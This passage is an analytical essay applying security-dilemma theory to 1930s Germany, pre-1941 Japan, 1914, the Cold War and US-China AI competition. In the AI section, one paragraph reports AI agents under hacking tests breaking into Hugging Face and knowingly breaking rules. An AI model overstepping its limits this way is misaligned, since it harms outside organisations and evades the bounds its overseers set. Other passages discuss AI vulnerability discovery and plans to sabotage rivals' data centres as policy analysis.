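Randall Schweller, an American political scientist, argued in 1996 that the security dilemma has little left to explain once theorists assume that all states want only security. If every state is content with what it has and knows that the others are too, none has a reason to be afraid, and if some states are aggressors, they cause the wars. Schweller (2010) returned to the concept in *The logic and illogic of the security dilemma and contemporary realism*, a reply to a critic.

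The usual answer is that fear requires only the possibility of an aggressor. Neither Arvenia nor Belmark has to be one, as long as neither can rule the other out. But the possibility must be large enough to matter, which we can check with Kydd's threshold. If everybody knew that one state in 100 was an aggressor, trust would be 99%. With the invented payoffs used earlier, cooperation requires only 67%. Trust of 99% would be too low only if the loss from misplaced trust were more than 99 times the gain from cooperation.

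So Schweller is partly right. In a world with hardly any aggressors, harmless and well-informed states would seriously fear each other only where a mistake would be close to fatal. But leaders who remember a past aggressor will reasonably put the odds of facing another well above one in 100, which makes a serious security dilemma much easier to fall into.

### Germany in the 1930s

Nazi Germany is the least disputed of the four cases. Herz saw no security dilemma there because Hitler's ambitions went far beyond safety, and Tang agrees. The best-known evidence of those ambitions is Colonel Friedrich Hossbach's memorandum of a meeting on 5 November 1937, at which Hitler told his foreign minister and military chiefs that Germany could get the space it needed only by force, and must do so by 1943 to 1945 at the latest.

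The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in 1961 that this was just talk, and that Hitler was an opportunist without a timetable. Tang's test does not require a timetable, because a leader who takes neighbouring countries whenever he can do so at little risk intends to threaten them, whether or not he has chosen the dates. Fear also explains little of what Hitler did. Jervis includes Nazi Germany among the states willing to risk their own survival for a chance to shape the world according to their values.

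Booth and Wheeler reach a different verdict because they consider the case from the British government's point of view. In the mid-1930s, that government was unsure what Germany's new regime wanted. Confronting Germany might strengthen the nationalism that the Versailles settlement had already provoked, but accepting its new military status might leave Britain behind in an arms race. In June 1935 Britain partly accepted that status by signing an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35% of the size of Britain's.

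Much of the evidence British leaders had about German aims fitted two explanations. Both a Germany that wanted only to escape the Versailles restrictions and one bent on conquest would have rearmed and sent troops back into the Rhineland, which was German territory, as Hitler did in March 1936. As an invented example, suppose a British official thought it 60% likely that German aims were limited, and that Germany had an 80% chance of marching into the Rhineland if they were and a 90% chance if they were not. The march should then have lowered his estimate only to 57%. In March 1939, Hitler occupied Prague, where few Germans lived. If the chance of that was 5% with limited aims and 70% with unlimited ones, the official's estimate should have dropped from 57% to about 9%. The example helps explain how officials could watch Germany rearm for years without changing their minds and then change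 them within weeks.

By the end of that month, Britain had promised to defend Poland. In Booth and Wheeler's terms, it had largely settled its dilemma of interpretation and now faced a strategic challenge. Herz and Tang would say that Britain had faced an expansionist threat all along.

Uncertainty about Hitler's intentions is only a partial excuse, however, because some of the evidence was public. He had written in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s that Germany should take land in the east, though readers could reasonably doubt that he would act in office on what he had written in prison.

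### Japan before 1941

Japan is harder to judge, because the case that it acted out of fear is much stronger. Taliaferro attributes its expansion to insecurity. Many Japanese officers had concluded from Germany's defeat in 1918 that a country dependent on imports could not survive a long war. Japan had little oil or iron of its own. The Soviet Union lay to its north, and the American and British navies lay across its sea routes. Controlling Manchuria, and later much of China, was supposed to solve these problems.

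Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and went to war with China in 1937. The conquests were meant to provide resources, but the war consumed them and turned the United States, Japan's main supplier of oil, against Japan. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Washington froze Japan's assets, which in practice cut off the oil. The navy had fuel for perhaps two years, so its leaders calculated that they had to fight soon or not at all. In November Japan's leaders decided to go to war if diplomacy failed, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

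Tang considers Japan a malign state from the start of this sequence, whatever it feared. This seems right about Japan and China, because Chinese leaders could have reassured Japan only by giving up territory, which would have meant helping Japan.

The United States did not want Japanese land, and in 1941 some Japanese leaders, especially in the navy, would have much preferred to avoid fighting the Americans. The American embargo resembled a security dilemma in one respect, since Washington meant it to restrain Japan but it convinced Tokyo that time was running out. But the talks failed mainly because the Americans wanted Japan to leave China and the Japanese army refused, rather than because the two governments doubted each other's good faith. Judged by what blocked a settlement, this was largely a real conflict over a conquest.

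Taliaferro's explanation is still useful because it shows what might have prevented the expansion earlier. Reliable access to trade in the 1920s and early 1930s might have weakened the officers who argued for self-sufficiency. By 1941 those officers had their empire, and reassuring them would also have meant letting them keep it.

### Europe in 1914

The First World War is the standard example of states that stumble into a war none of them wanted. On the spiral reading, each power armed and formed alliances to protect itself, and each took the others' preparations as a threat. Germany, between France and Russia, planned to defeat France quickly before Russia's slower army was ready. Russia began expanding its army, and German generals feared that their plan would no longer work once the expansion was complete, which was due around 1917. When Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July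 1914, partly because its leaders feared being caught unready, Germany's plan left almost no time to wait. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later.

Snyder accepts that fear was real by 1914 but argues that Germany had largely caused its own encirclement. In his view, Germany was an imperialist power that wanted gains, preferably without a general war. Its challenges to France over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, and its new battle fleet, drove France, Britain and Russia closer together. German planners made the encirclement worse by committing themselves to attack first.

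The evidence on German aims is abundant but does not settle the matter. In September 1914, the chancellor's office drew up a programme that would have turned Belgium into a vassal state and put much of Europe under German economic control. The programme was central to the historian Fritz Fischer's argument that Germany had sought such power before the war. His critics answered that it was written five weeks into the fighting, when victory seemed near, and may show only aims that the war had prompted.

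Many Germans also refused to separate safety from expansion. Jervis notes that they saw their choice before 1914 as "world power or decline". Given this belief, whether Germany wanted security or gains has no clear answer. Tang needs to know only whether Germany meant to get its security at others' expense, which is easier to judge. A planned preventive war against Russia would meet that test, but historians disagree about how far Germany planned such a war and how far it merely accepted the risk of one.

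It also matters which pair of states one picks. Austria-Hungary's leaders had decided by mid-July to crush Serbia, and had written an ultimatum that they expected Serbia to reject. This was not a security dilemma in Tang's sense. The best candidate is Germany and Russia, since neither seems to have had a fixed plan to attack the other and each feared the other's mobilisation. Britain and Germany are in between, because the naval race frightened both but the Germans had built their fleet partly to put pressure on Britain. Snyder's reading can therefore be right about some of the rivalries of 1914 while the spiral reading is right about others.

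The spiral reading seems strongest for the last week of July 1914, when the mobilisation timetables mattered most, and Snyder's reading seems strongest for the decade before. Jervis still treats the question as undecided after a century of research, and warns that the Cold War is unlikely to be clearer.

### The Cold War

Neither Kydd nor Tang treats the early Cold War as a clash between two states without aggressive aims. Tang thinks the nature of the conflict changed after Stalin died in 1953. The Jervis article that stunned Gavin works through the evidence for the whole period.

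He first sets out what the archives should contain if the Cold War was a security dilemma. There should be evidence that leaders on both sides deeply feared attack, saw their own policies as protecting the status quo, and welcomed measures to stabilise it. There should also be evidence that they seized chances to expand only when they thought their own security required it.

Stalin fails this test in several places. He probed for gains in northern Iran and Turkey, and in 1950 he authorised North Korea's attack on the South, which Jervis finds even harder to explain as a search for security. He held back elsewhere, as in Greece, but mainly where he expected strong Western resistance. Letters between him and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in autumn 1945 show a belief that the British and Americans were hostile at heart and understood only strength. Jervis thinks little would have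 made Stalin feel secure except a complete American withdrawal from Western Europe and a continent too weak to oppose him. Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home, so good relations would themselves have threatened him.

American conduct complicates any account of the early Cold War with one malign state and one benign one. The post-war status quo suited the United States, which would gladly have frozen it. But its leaders did not believe that the Soviet Union would let it last, so they set out to reduce Soviet power. A 1948 policy statement made this an official objective, and the United States pursued it through covert operations in Eastern Europe. As Jervis puts it, "it was fear that motivated the United States to seek gains". Tang's test disregards motives, so applying it evenly to both states might make the early Cold War a deadlock instead of an expansionist threat.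 One could defend American policy as a response to an aggressor, but Stalin would have defended Soviet policy the same way.

Whether the rivalry after Stalin was a security dilemma depends on which part of it one examines. In Europe, Jervis finds the outlines of a settlement acceptable to both sides by the early 1950s, but they took almost 25 years to formalise it. He thinks they might have done so sooner if each had understood the other's fears. He also sees elements of a security dilemma in the nuclear arms race after the mid-1960s, when leaders on both sides feared inferiority more than they hoped to profit from superiority.

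The clearest example is the Soviet army in Europe. Jervis sees no reason to believe that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked attack on Western Europe after 1950. But they kept a large force there in an offensive posture, so Western planners had to assume the worst. The United States responded by developing more nuclear options, which threatened the Soviet Union. Moscow would have been safer with a defensive posture, as Gorbachev eventually recognized.

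Competition in the Third World was different. Soviet leaders thought history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along. When John F. Kennedy met Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961, he asked in effect that the struggle of ideas not threaten either side's vital interests. Khrushchev replied that nobody could stop an idea from spreading, and that conflict would be inevitable if the Americans tried. To him, promising to preserve the status quo would have meant promising to resist history. American leaders believed that one country's fall to communism would lead to others, so they treated even distant losses as dangerous.

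Jervis concludes that the Cold War contained elements of a security dilemma, but that its root cause was at best a clash of social systems. Even excellent diplomacy probably could not have ended it while both sides kept their basic beliefs. It ended only after Gorbachev gave up the idea that international politics was a form of class struggle. This complicates Kydd's use of Gorbachev as an example of successful reassurance. In Kydd's model, a concession reveals preferences that a state already had. If Jervis is right, Gorbachev's concessions convinced the West partly because Soviet preferences had changed, and the same concessions from Khrushchev would have been misleading.

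Analysts can also reach opposite verdicts on the same event, depending on whether they consider a leader's immediate or ultimate aim. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962, and historians later found signs that he wanted them partly to press the Americans over West Berlin, which makes the move look offensive. But he seems to have wanted concessions over Berlin to prop up East Germany and keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, which looks defensive. Tang would judge the move by the pressure on Berlin, while Glaser would also consider the fear behind it, because a negotiator might have been able to relieve that fear.

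In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis recalls giving different answers over the years to the question of whether a search for security drove both sides. He also wonders whether partisanship shaped his early views on foreign policy, since he was a Democrat while Eisenhower was in office and wanted reasons to criticise the Republicans.

### The verdicts side by side

In the table, an asterisk marks an inference from an account's definition.

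| Case | Tang | Booth and Wheeler | Kydd | Another verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany in the 1930s** | Malign state, so no dilemma | A dilemma for Britain while it doubted German aims | Justified mistrust* | Herz: no security dilemma |
| **Japan before 1941** | Malign state, so no dilemma | A dilemma for Washington while it doubted Japanese aims* | Justified mistrust, unless Japan would have stopped once it felt safe* | Taliaferro: insecurity drove the expansion |
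| **Europe in 1914** | Depends on the pair, and on German aims* | A dilemma for any government still in doubt* | Tragic only where both sides preferred peace* | Snyder: an imperialist's dilemma |
| **The Cold War** | No dilemma under Stalin; its nature changed afterwards | A dilemma whenever leaders were in doubt* | Justified mistrust at the start; reassurance under Gorbachev | Jervis: elements of a dilemma within a clash of social systems |

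Rosato thinks great powers are always under the security dilemma, so he would count all four cases, which makes his version of the term of little use for telling these rivalries apart. Booth and Wheeler's column has a similar weakness because leaders were in doubt at some point in every case, although their account at least identifies when. Tang's column separates the cases best, but only because historians have had decades to fill it in.

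### What historians could see and leaders could not

Historians had records of what leaders told each other in private, which are the best evidence of intentions in Tang's sense. But the British cabinet did not have Hossbach's memorandum in 1937, and American officials could not read Stalin's letters to Molotov.

The archives also contain evidence of what leaders thought they were risking. Many in the West took the invasion of South Korea as proof that Stalin would take large risks to expand. Later evidence indicates that he approved it only because he was convinced the United States would not fight. If so, he was still dangerous, but easier to deter than he had appeared. The evidence on Cuba instead made Khrushchev look worse, since he had once seemed to be only defending an ally and restoring a balance. Secrecy can therefore make a rival look better or worse than it is.

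Historians can also learn what a government never planned. Western leaders in the 1970s could count Soviet tanks but could not check Soviet files for a serious plan to launch an unprovoked attack. Even now, Jervis says only that nobody has yet found one.

Some questions remain open even with access to Soviet files. These files cannot refute claims that American expansionism caused the Cold War, because those claims concern American motives. Official assessments of the Western threat are often vague, so historians still find it hard to say how much Soviet leaders feared an attack. No document can establish how Stalin would have responded to an offer he never received.

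Occasionally an insider did speak at the time. In 1946, Maxim Litvinov, a former Soviet foreign minister, privately told the CBS correspondent Richard Hottelet that Moscow would meet Western concessions with further demands. A government that heard this would have had to decide whether Litvinov was speaking candidly or out of bitterness at Stalin, who had dismissed him seven years earlier.

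## Whether US-China AI competition meets the strict definition

Judgments about 1914 and the Cold War rest largely on documents that governments never meant their rivals to see. Outsiders studying the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI) have only budgets, regulations, speeches and some reports of spying. This evidence is enough to check two of Tang's essential conditions, anarchy and the accumulation of power. It narrows the possibilities about whether either state has malign intentions, but doesn't settle the question.

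Tang's test applies to a pair of states over a period, so a technology cannot be a security dilemma by itself. The question is whether the American and Chinese governments are in one, and whether AI is part of the power each is building up because it fears the other. October 2022 is a sensible starting date, when Washington first imposed sweeping limits on China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

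### No authority above the two

The condition of anarchy holds because no authority can protect the United States and China from each other or enforce a promise between them. Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models since Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023, but none of these institutes can compel a great power to do anything. The two countries have agreed to talk about AI, and either could stop at any time.

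AI might one day end the anarchy between states. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every area, "could take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy". The security dilemma would then be over, because the loser could no longer do anything to protect itself. A state that falls behind in an ordinary arms race can try to catch up, so this possibility makes losing an AI race look much worse.

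### What each side is accumulating

The most visible build-up is in computing capacity, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy early in the Biden administration, writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese firms around 10%. The American lead in models is smaller. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, although Washington was tightening its chip controls over that period. Such estimates depend heavily on the tests used to compare models.

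Tang's condition requires power that includes some ability to attack. Chips and email-drafting chatbots don't provide that by themselves, but some uses of AI are military. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has ordered the armed forces to build AI into a variety of systems because "speed wins", and he accepts a higher risk of the AI misbehaving as a result. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that arms-race dynamics in military AI are already observable.

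Finding flaws in software is the clearest example of a defensive use of AI that also helps attackers. Most large programs contain mistakes that let an outsider read data or take control. A model finds these mistakes in the same way for a defender, who then corrects them, and for an attacker, who writes a program to exploit them. American and Chinese institutions run much of the same software, so a model that protects American hospitals can also find ways into Chinese ones.

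AI agents demonstrated this ability in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the incident the following month. Rendall and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules, but it is also evidence that they can break into a real company.

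What a government does with a software flaw can reveal something about its intentions. It can publish a fix, which protects everyone who installs it, including its rival. It can also keep the flaw secret as a weapon, which leaves its own hospitals exposed. But the rival sees only the published fixes and cannot tell how many flaws the government has kept secret.

Each government already believes the other is preparing to attack. In February 2024 American agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had established access to US infrastructure networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing denied it, and in October 2025 accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's standard time.

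The build-up in military AI and cyber operations meets Tang's condition of accumulation, and chips count insofar as they support those uses. Fear also drives some of the build-up on both sides. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause in American development could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and according to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chinese policymakers have an incentive to become self-reliant across their whole chip supply. Part of that incentive is plainly fear of being cut off.

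### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Tang argues that the offence-defence balance cannot create a security dilemma, but Jervis holds that it strongly affects how dangerous one is. In a 2019 article, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled attacks that exploit software flaws. In their model, growing investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use a flaw only if it has found the flaw and the defender has not fixed it.

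| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender corrects everything it finds | Usable flaws if one in five of its corrections comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 4.1 |

When attacker and defender are both bad at finding software flaws, the attacker finds few. When both are fairly good at it, the attacker finds many flaws that the defender has missed. When both find nearly everything, the attacker has almost nothing left to exploit, provided that the defender patches in time. If there is some delay, the attacker keeps most of its advantage. Better AI may therefore eventually make software safer, but only for organisations that patch quickly, and electricity companies and hospitals are often slow. The table also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same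 flaws, which helps the defender.

Nobody knows where on this curve the two countries are, and other uses of AI have no comparable model. Some analysts fear that AI will help attackers invent biological weapons, or locate submarines and mobile missile launchers well enough for one country to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single strike. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could stop such a strike even if a superintelligence planned it. Arbel and Tokson (2026) add in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that many of China's nuclear systems are not on networks that hackers could reach. These arguments concern systems that nobody has built, so the evidence does not yet support a confident answer either way.

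Governments also lack a good way to measure AI. They can count aircraft and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI's capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore study the same systems honestly and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. A state that feared a disarming strike might be quick to fire in a crisis, even if its fear was mistaken.

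### Which contests make anyone less safe

Much of the competition has little to do with security. Kahl doubts there is a single race. He sees separate contests over the best models, over computing capacity, over whose technology other countries adopt, and over putting AI into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not bring a lead in the others. He thinks the most likely result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American firms sell the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper technology abroad and use AI in machines.

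Kahl's point helps in applying Tang's test because a state can lose some of these contests without becoming less secure. The Asia Society counted four Chinese models among the six most used in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. It also reports that video generators from the Chinese firms Kuaishou and ByteDance were beating OpenAI's and Google's. These results cost American companies revenue and perhaps some prestige, but they put no American in more danger. Similarly, Arvenia would have no reason to mobilize its army if Belmark's railway carriages outsold its own.

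| Contest | What the loser risks | Bearing on Tang's test |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer and business AI | Sales and prestige | None by itself |
| Technical standards and foreign customers | Influence and some independence | Slight, unless the winner can use the dependence as a threat |
| Chips and data centres | A slower start in every other contest | Counts as far as it supports military uses |
| Cyber operations and weapons | Exposure to attack | Counts directly |
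| Superintelligence | Possibly its ability to defend itself | Would outweigh the rest if a government seriously pursued a decisive lead |

The commercial and military contests overlap. Profits from business AI pay for chips, and the same data centre can serve both a bank and an air force. Politicians make the overlap look complete. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind "everywhere". One way to separate the motives is to ask whether a government would still object to a rival's success if that success had no military value. Some American officials probably would, and to that extent they are competing for wealth or standing rather than out of fear.

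Arbel and Tokson are more sceptical than Kahl. They argue that a race needs a finish line, and military AI has none. Leads also tend not to last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. It kept its methods quiet, but competitors could see that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. The American developer Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and unwritten know-how, whereas AI research spreads through papers and through people who change jobs.

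If AI leads are short-lived, coming second does less harm and any security dilemma should be milder. But AI might learn to improve itself so fast that a small lead grows instead of shrinking. That would undo Arbel and Tokson's argument, though they doubt it will happen because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Also, a government that believes its advances are leaking to its rival has more reason to hide its work and deny the rival supplies, the steps that alarm the rival most.

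A security dilemma doesn't require a race anyway, since Arvenia and Belmark were in one without racing towards anything. Arbel and Tokson themselves think that talk of a race "manufactures" a security dilemma, because each country reads the other's investment as a sign of aggression. Tang would object to "manufactures", since he thinks rhetoric can only activate a dormant dilemma or make it worse. Rhetoric could even stop the competition from counting as a security dilemma, because officials who talked themselves into wanting to subdue China would no longer have benign intentions.

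Rendall and colleagues write more cautiously that the prospect of world domination through superintelligence "risks setting off an intense security dilemma", not that one is under way. They think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and that Washington does not seem to have raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly relaxed its chip controls. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed nearly all of the story that China is in such a race.

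Companies have contributed to this fear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, addressed to Donald Trump the day after attending his 2025 inauguration. It read "America Must Win the AI War". Companies with an interest in such warnings can still be right. Even if they exaggerate, officials who believe them are afraid, and in Tang's account fear does not have to be accurate to count.

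In Tang's terms, the competition over superintelligence looks mostly dormant because only one side is visibly preoccupied with it, but the competition over chips, cyber operations and military AI is active.

### What the two governments want

The American AI plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and in its foreword Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Much of the plan is about removing regulations, building data centres and exporting American technology. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. Trump made a similar claim in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

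China's State Council published its main AI plan in 2017, which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 it added an "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) summarises Beijing's approach as treating AI as infrastructure. Days after the American plan appeared, China also proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

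China's documents sound gentler than the American ones, but this is weak evidence of its intentions, because a government that wanted to catch up quietly would also have good reason to talk about hospitals and cooperation. Both governments want to lead, which is malign in Tang's sense only if they mean to do it by threatening each other. Neither plan makes clear whether they do, and Washington may not have decided yet. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* observes that neither governments nor companies have a clear vision of what winning would look like.

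Intentions towards Taiwan matter at least as much as intentions about AI, because Tang's test covers the whole relationship between two states. China claims the island as its territory and has never renounced the use of force to take it. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. If Chinese leaders have decided to attack, it would be difficult to call their military AI defensive, even if their plans for AI itself are peaceful. If they hold force in reserve only to deter a declaration of independence, their military AI could be defensive too.

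### Two readings of the chip controls

The October 2022 rules limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, including some products that foreign companies make with American technology. Later rules covered more chips and equipment and many more Chinese companies. In April 2025 the US government also stopped exports of the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. But in December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, its second most powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

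On one reading, these controls are a response to fear. AI chips can help design weapons and break into networks, and refusing to sell them to a rival is much milder than pointing a missile at it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in April 2023 that the controls covered a narrow slice of technology and were not a "technology blockade". China could still buy ordinary chips, trade with most of the world and build what it liked at home.

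The other reading starts from an earlier speech, in September 2022, in which Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". A state that wants only to be safe needs just enough of a lead to deter attack. Seeking the largest possible lead means wanting the rival to be as weak as possible, and the rival will notice. The controls also fell on companies with civilian businesses. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that all the leading Chinese model developers are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces, and that Washington meant to slow them down. He may be too confident, since a US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military, and an army can also use a civilian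 model, especially one that anybody can download.

Tang's test depends on the purpose of the controls, whatever American officials fear. The controls are compatible with a security dilemma if they are meant to prevent China from gaining the means to attack, but not if they are meant to keep China unable to defend itself. The same regulation could serve either purpose, and different officials may well have supported it for different reasons.

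The H200 decision is some evidence against both the darker reading and the fearful one. A government determined to hold China down would hardly sell it powerful chips, and a government that thought these chips a grave danger would not sell them either. The decision fits best with a government that was thinking mainly about trade. Kahl describes the reasoning as a belief that "good enough" chips could earn money for American companies and spread American standards while the United States kept its lead.

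The same questions apply to China's response. By May 2025 it had banned exports of some critical minerals and rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for electric motors and many weapons. In October it announced much wider controls, under which it would in principle refuse licences for foreign military use, and in November it suspended them for a year. Beijing could describe these measures as a response to American pressure, and their timing supports the claim. An American planner could reply that China had spent years building a near-monopoly that it could use to stop the production of American weapons. By February 2026, according to TIME's *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the US and China* (2026), both governments had relaxed their controls on chips and rare earths. Two governments that meant only to cripple each other would have been less willing to relax them,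 though a pause also suits a country that needs time to build its own supply.

### Would seeking dominance end the dilemma?

"Dominance" could mean selling most of the world's AI, having the strongest armed forces, or being able to dictate to China. Selling more than a rival threatens nobody. Having stronger forces frightens the rival, but a state may want them only to deter, and by most measures the United States has had the world's strongest forces throughout the period. Only the ability to dictate is clearly a malign aim, because a state seeks it to leave its rival defenceless.

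Arbel and Tokson argue that because knowledge spreads, a country could win a lasting military victory in AI only by conquering its competitor, destroying its ability to do AI research, or terrifying it into permanent submission. If they are right, an official who means "unchallenged" literally, and has thought it through, has malign intentions in Tang's sense. They allow that policymakers may not have thought that far. It seems more likely that most have not, and that "dominance" works in Washington partly as a slogan for deregulation, but Beijing cannot safely assume so.

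A private proposal comes closer to the malign version. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to win a healthy lead and use it to set up an international safety regime for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues object that Washington would have to intimidate China into accepting the regime, or disarm China and overthrow its government. Aschenbrenner wanted the lead partly to gain time to make AI safe, a benign motive. But a government that adopted his plan and was ready to force it on China would still be an offensive realist state.

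### Would threatening sabotage end it?

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Wang proposed a different way to keep the peace, modelled on nuclear deterrence. If any state tried to control superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, going as far as bombing data centres. Since each state would expect this, none would try. The three think great powers are already more or less in this position.

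Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would carry out such a threat. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop the project, and bombing a nuclear-armed country because of its computers would be an extraordinary risk. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* describes the same choice from China's side. If Chinese planners believed that the United States was about to succeed, they would have to choose between permanent subordination and an attack, perhaps with limited strikes. Triolo adds that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to success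 using chips made there.

A sabotage threat resembles ordinary deterrence because it takes effect only if the other side crosses a line. But nuclear deterrence, at least in its simplest form, threatens a state that attacks, while a sabotage threat is against a state that builds something, which might be harmless. Suppose Arvenia decides to blow up Belmark's rocket factory as soon as Belmark starts work on a longer-range model. Fear may be Arvenia's only motive, but it now intends to attack a neighbour that has not attacked it.

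Under Tang's definition, a firm decision to sabotage a rival's AI projects is a malign intention, whatever the motive. A government that made this decision would therefore end the security dilemma, and if both governments made it, they would be in deadlock. This is awkward, because two governments that wanted only safety and adopted the proposal in the hope of keeping the peace would be classed with two conquerors. Kydd, who classifies states by their preferences, could still call them trustworthy.

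One objection to Tang's verdict is that sabotage would be close to self-defence if a rival were about to gain the power to disarm everyone else and meant to use it. But the saboteur would have to know that the rival meant to use it, and would then be facing a predator rather than a security dilemma. A state that planned sabotage without knowing its rival's intentions would be planning to attack on suspicion.

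A security dilemma ends when one side decides to attack the other, for example by giving an order to disable its data centres once they reach a certain size. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has announced such a decision. The ability to sabotage data centres does not end a dilemma, and neither does a contingency plan, because most armed forces plan for wars that their governments never intend to start. Spying on a rival's projects is not enough either, and may even reduce fear. Software hidden in the other side's power grid is harder to classify, because a state might have put it there to retaliate or to strike first.

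### A conditional verdict

The public evidence as of October 2026 satisfies Tang's conditions of anarchy and accumulation, so the classification depends on facts the two governments do not disclose. The table lists the most important ones.

| Question | Answer inside the definition | Answer outside it |
|---|---|---|
| What does Washington want a lead for? | To deter an attack | To leave China unable to defend itself, or to force a change of government |
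| What would persuade Washington to lift the chip controls? | Good evidence that the chips would not strengthen China's ability to attack | Nothing, as long as China might become an equal |
| What does Beijing want from AI in its armed forces? | To avoid coercion and keep its nuclear deterrent working | To take Taiwan, or drive American forces out of Asia, by force |
| What has either government decided about the other's data centres? | To watch them, and to strike them only in a war the other has begun | To sabotage them to prevent progress |

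If both governments' private answers fall in the middle column, the rivalry is a security dilemma, and a fairly serious one, because neither can easily tell the other's defensive capabilities from its offensive ones. If only one government's answer falls in the right column, the rivalry is an expansionist threat, and if both do, it is a deadlock. If agencies disagree or a cabinet has no settled answer, the rivalry is in Tang's grey area.

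The public record leans slightly towards the middle column. Each side has loosened controls it would have kept if it were set on crippling the other, and neither has said it intends to disarm its rival or wreck its AI projects. Trump's demand for unchallenged dominance, the reported intrusions into infrastructure and China's refusal to rule out force over Taiwan count against this reading. Taiwan matters most, because a decision there could take the rivalry outside the definition even if neither government ever made a hostile decision about AI.

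## US-China AI competition as a problem of interpretation and trust

Officials in Washington and Beijing must act before they can check each other's intentions in the archives, so Booth and Wheeler's test, which starts from leaders' doubts, suits them better than Tang's.

### A model kept from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, had found thousands of unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them was 27 years old. The company let a chosen group of organisations use the model to defend themselves. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, conclude that a single firm can now produce the means of cyberattack on an industrial scale. (They add that Claude, an Anthropic model, largely wrote that part of their paper.)

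A Chinese official could see Anthropic's decision not to release the model as ordinary caution. Releasing it would have helped criminals attack software, and each repair would also protect the Chinese computers that run the same software. But the official could suspect that American intelligence agencies would learn of the flaws before the repairs reached China, or would use the model themselves. Anthropic and the US government would offer the same assurances whether or not that suspicion was correct.

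Beijing could try to reassure Washington by proposing that developers in both countries report serious flaws to each other, or deter it by having a Chinese company secretly build a similar model and stockpile flaws for retaliation. If Anthropic's caution was genuine, building the secret model would give Washington a hidden Chinese model to worry about. If it was not, relying on shared reporting could leave Chinese power stations exposed in a crisis over Taiwan.

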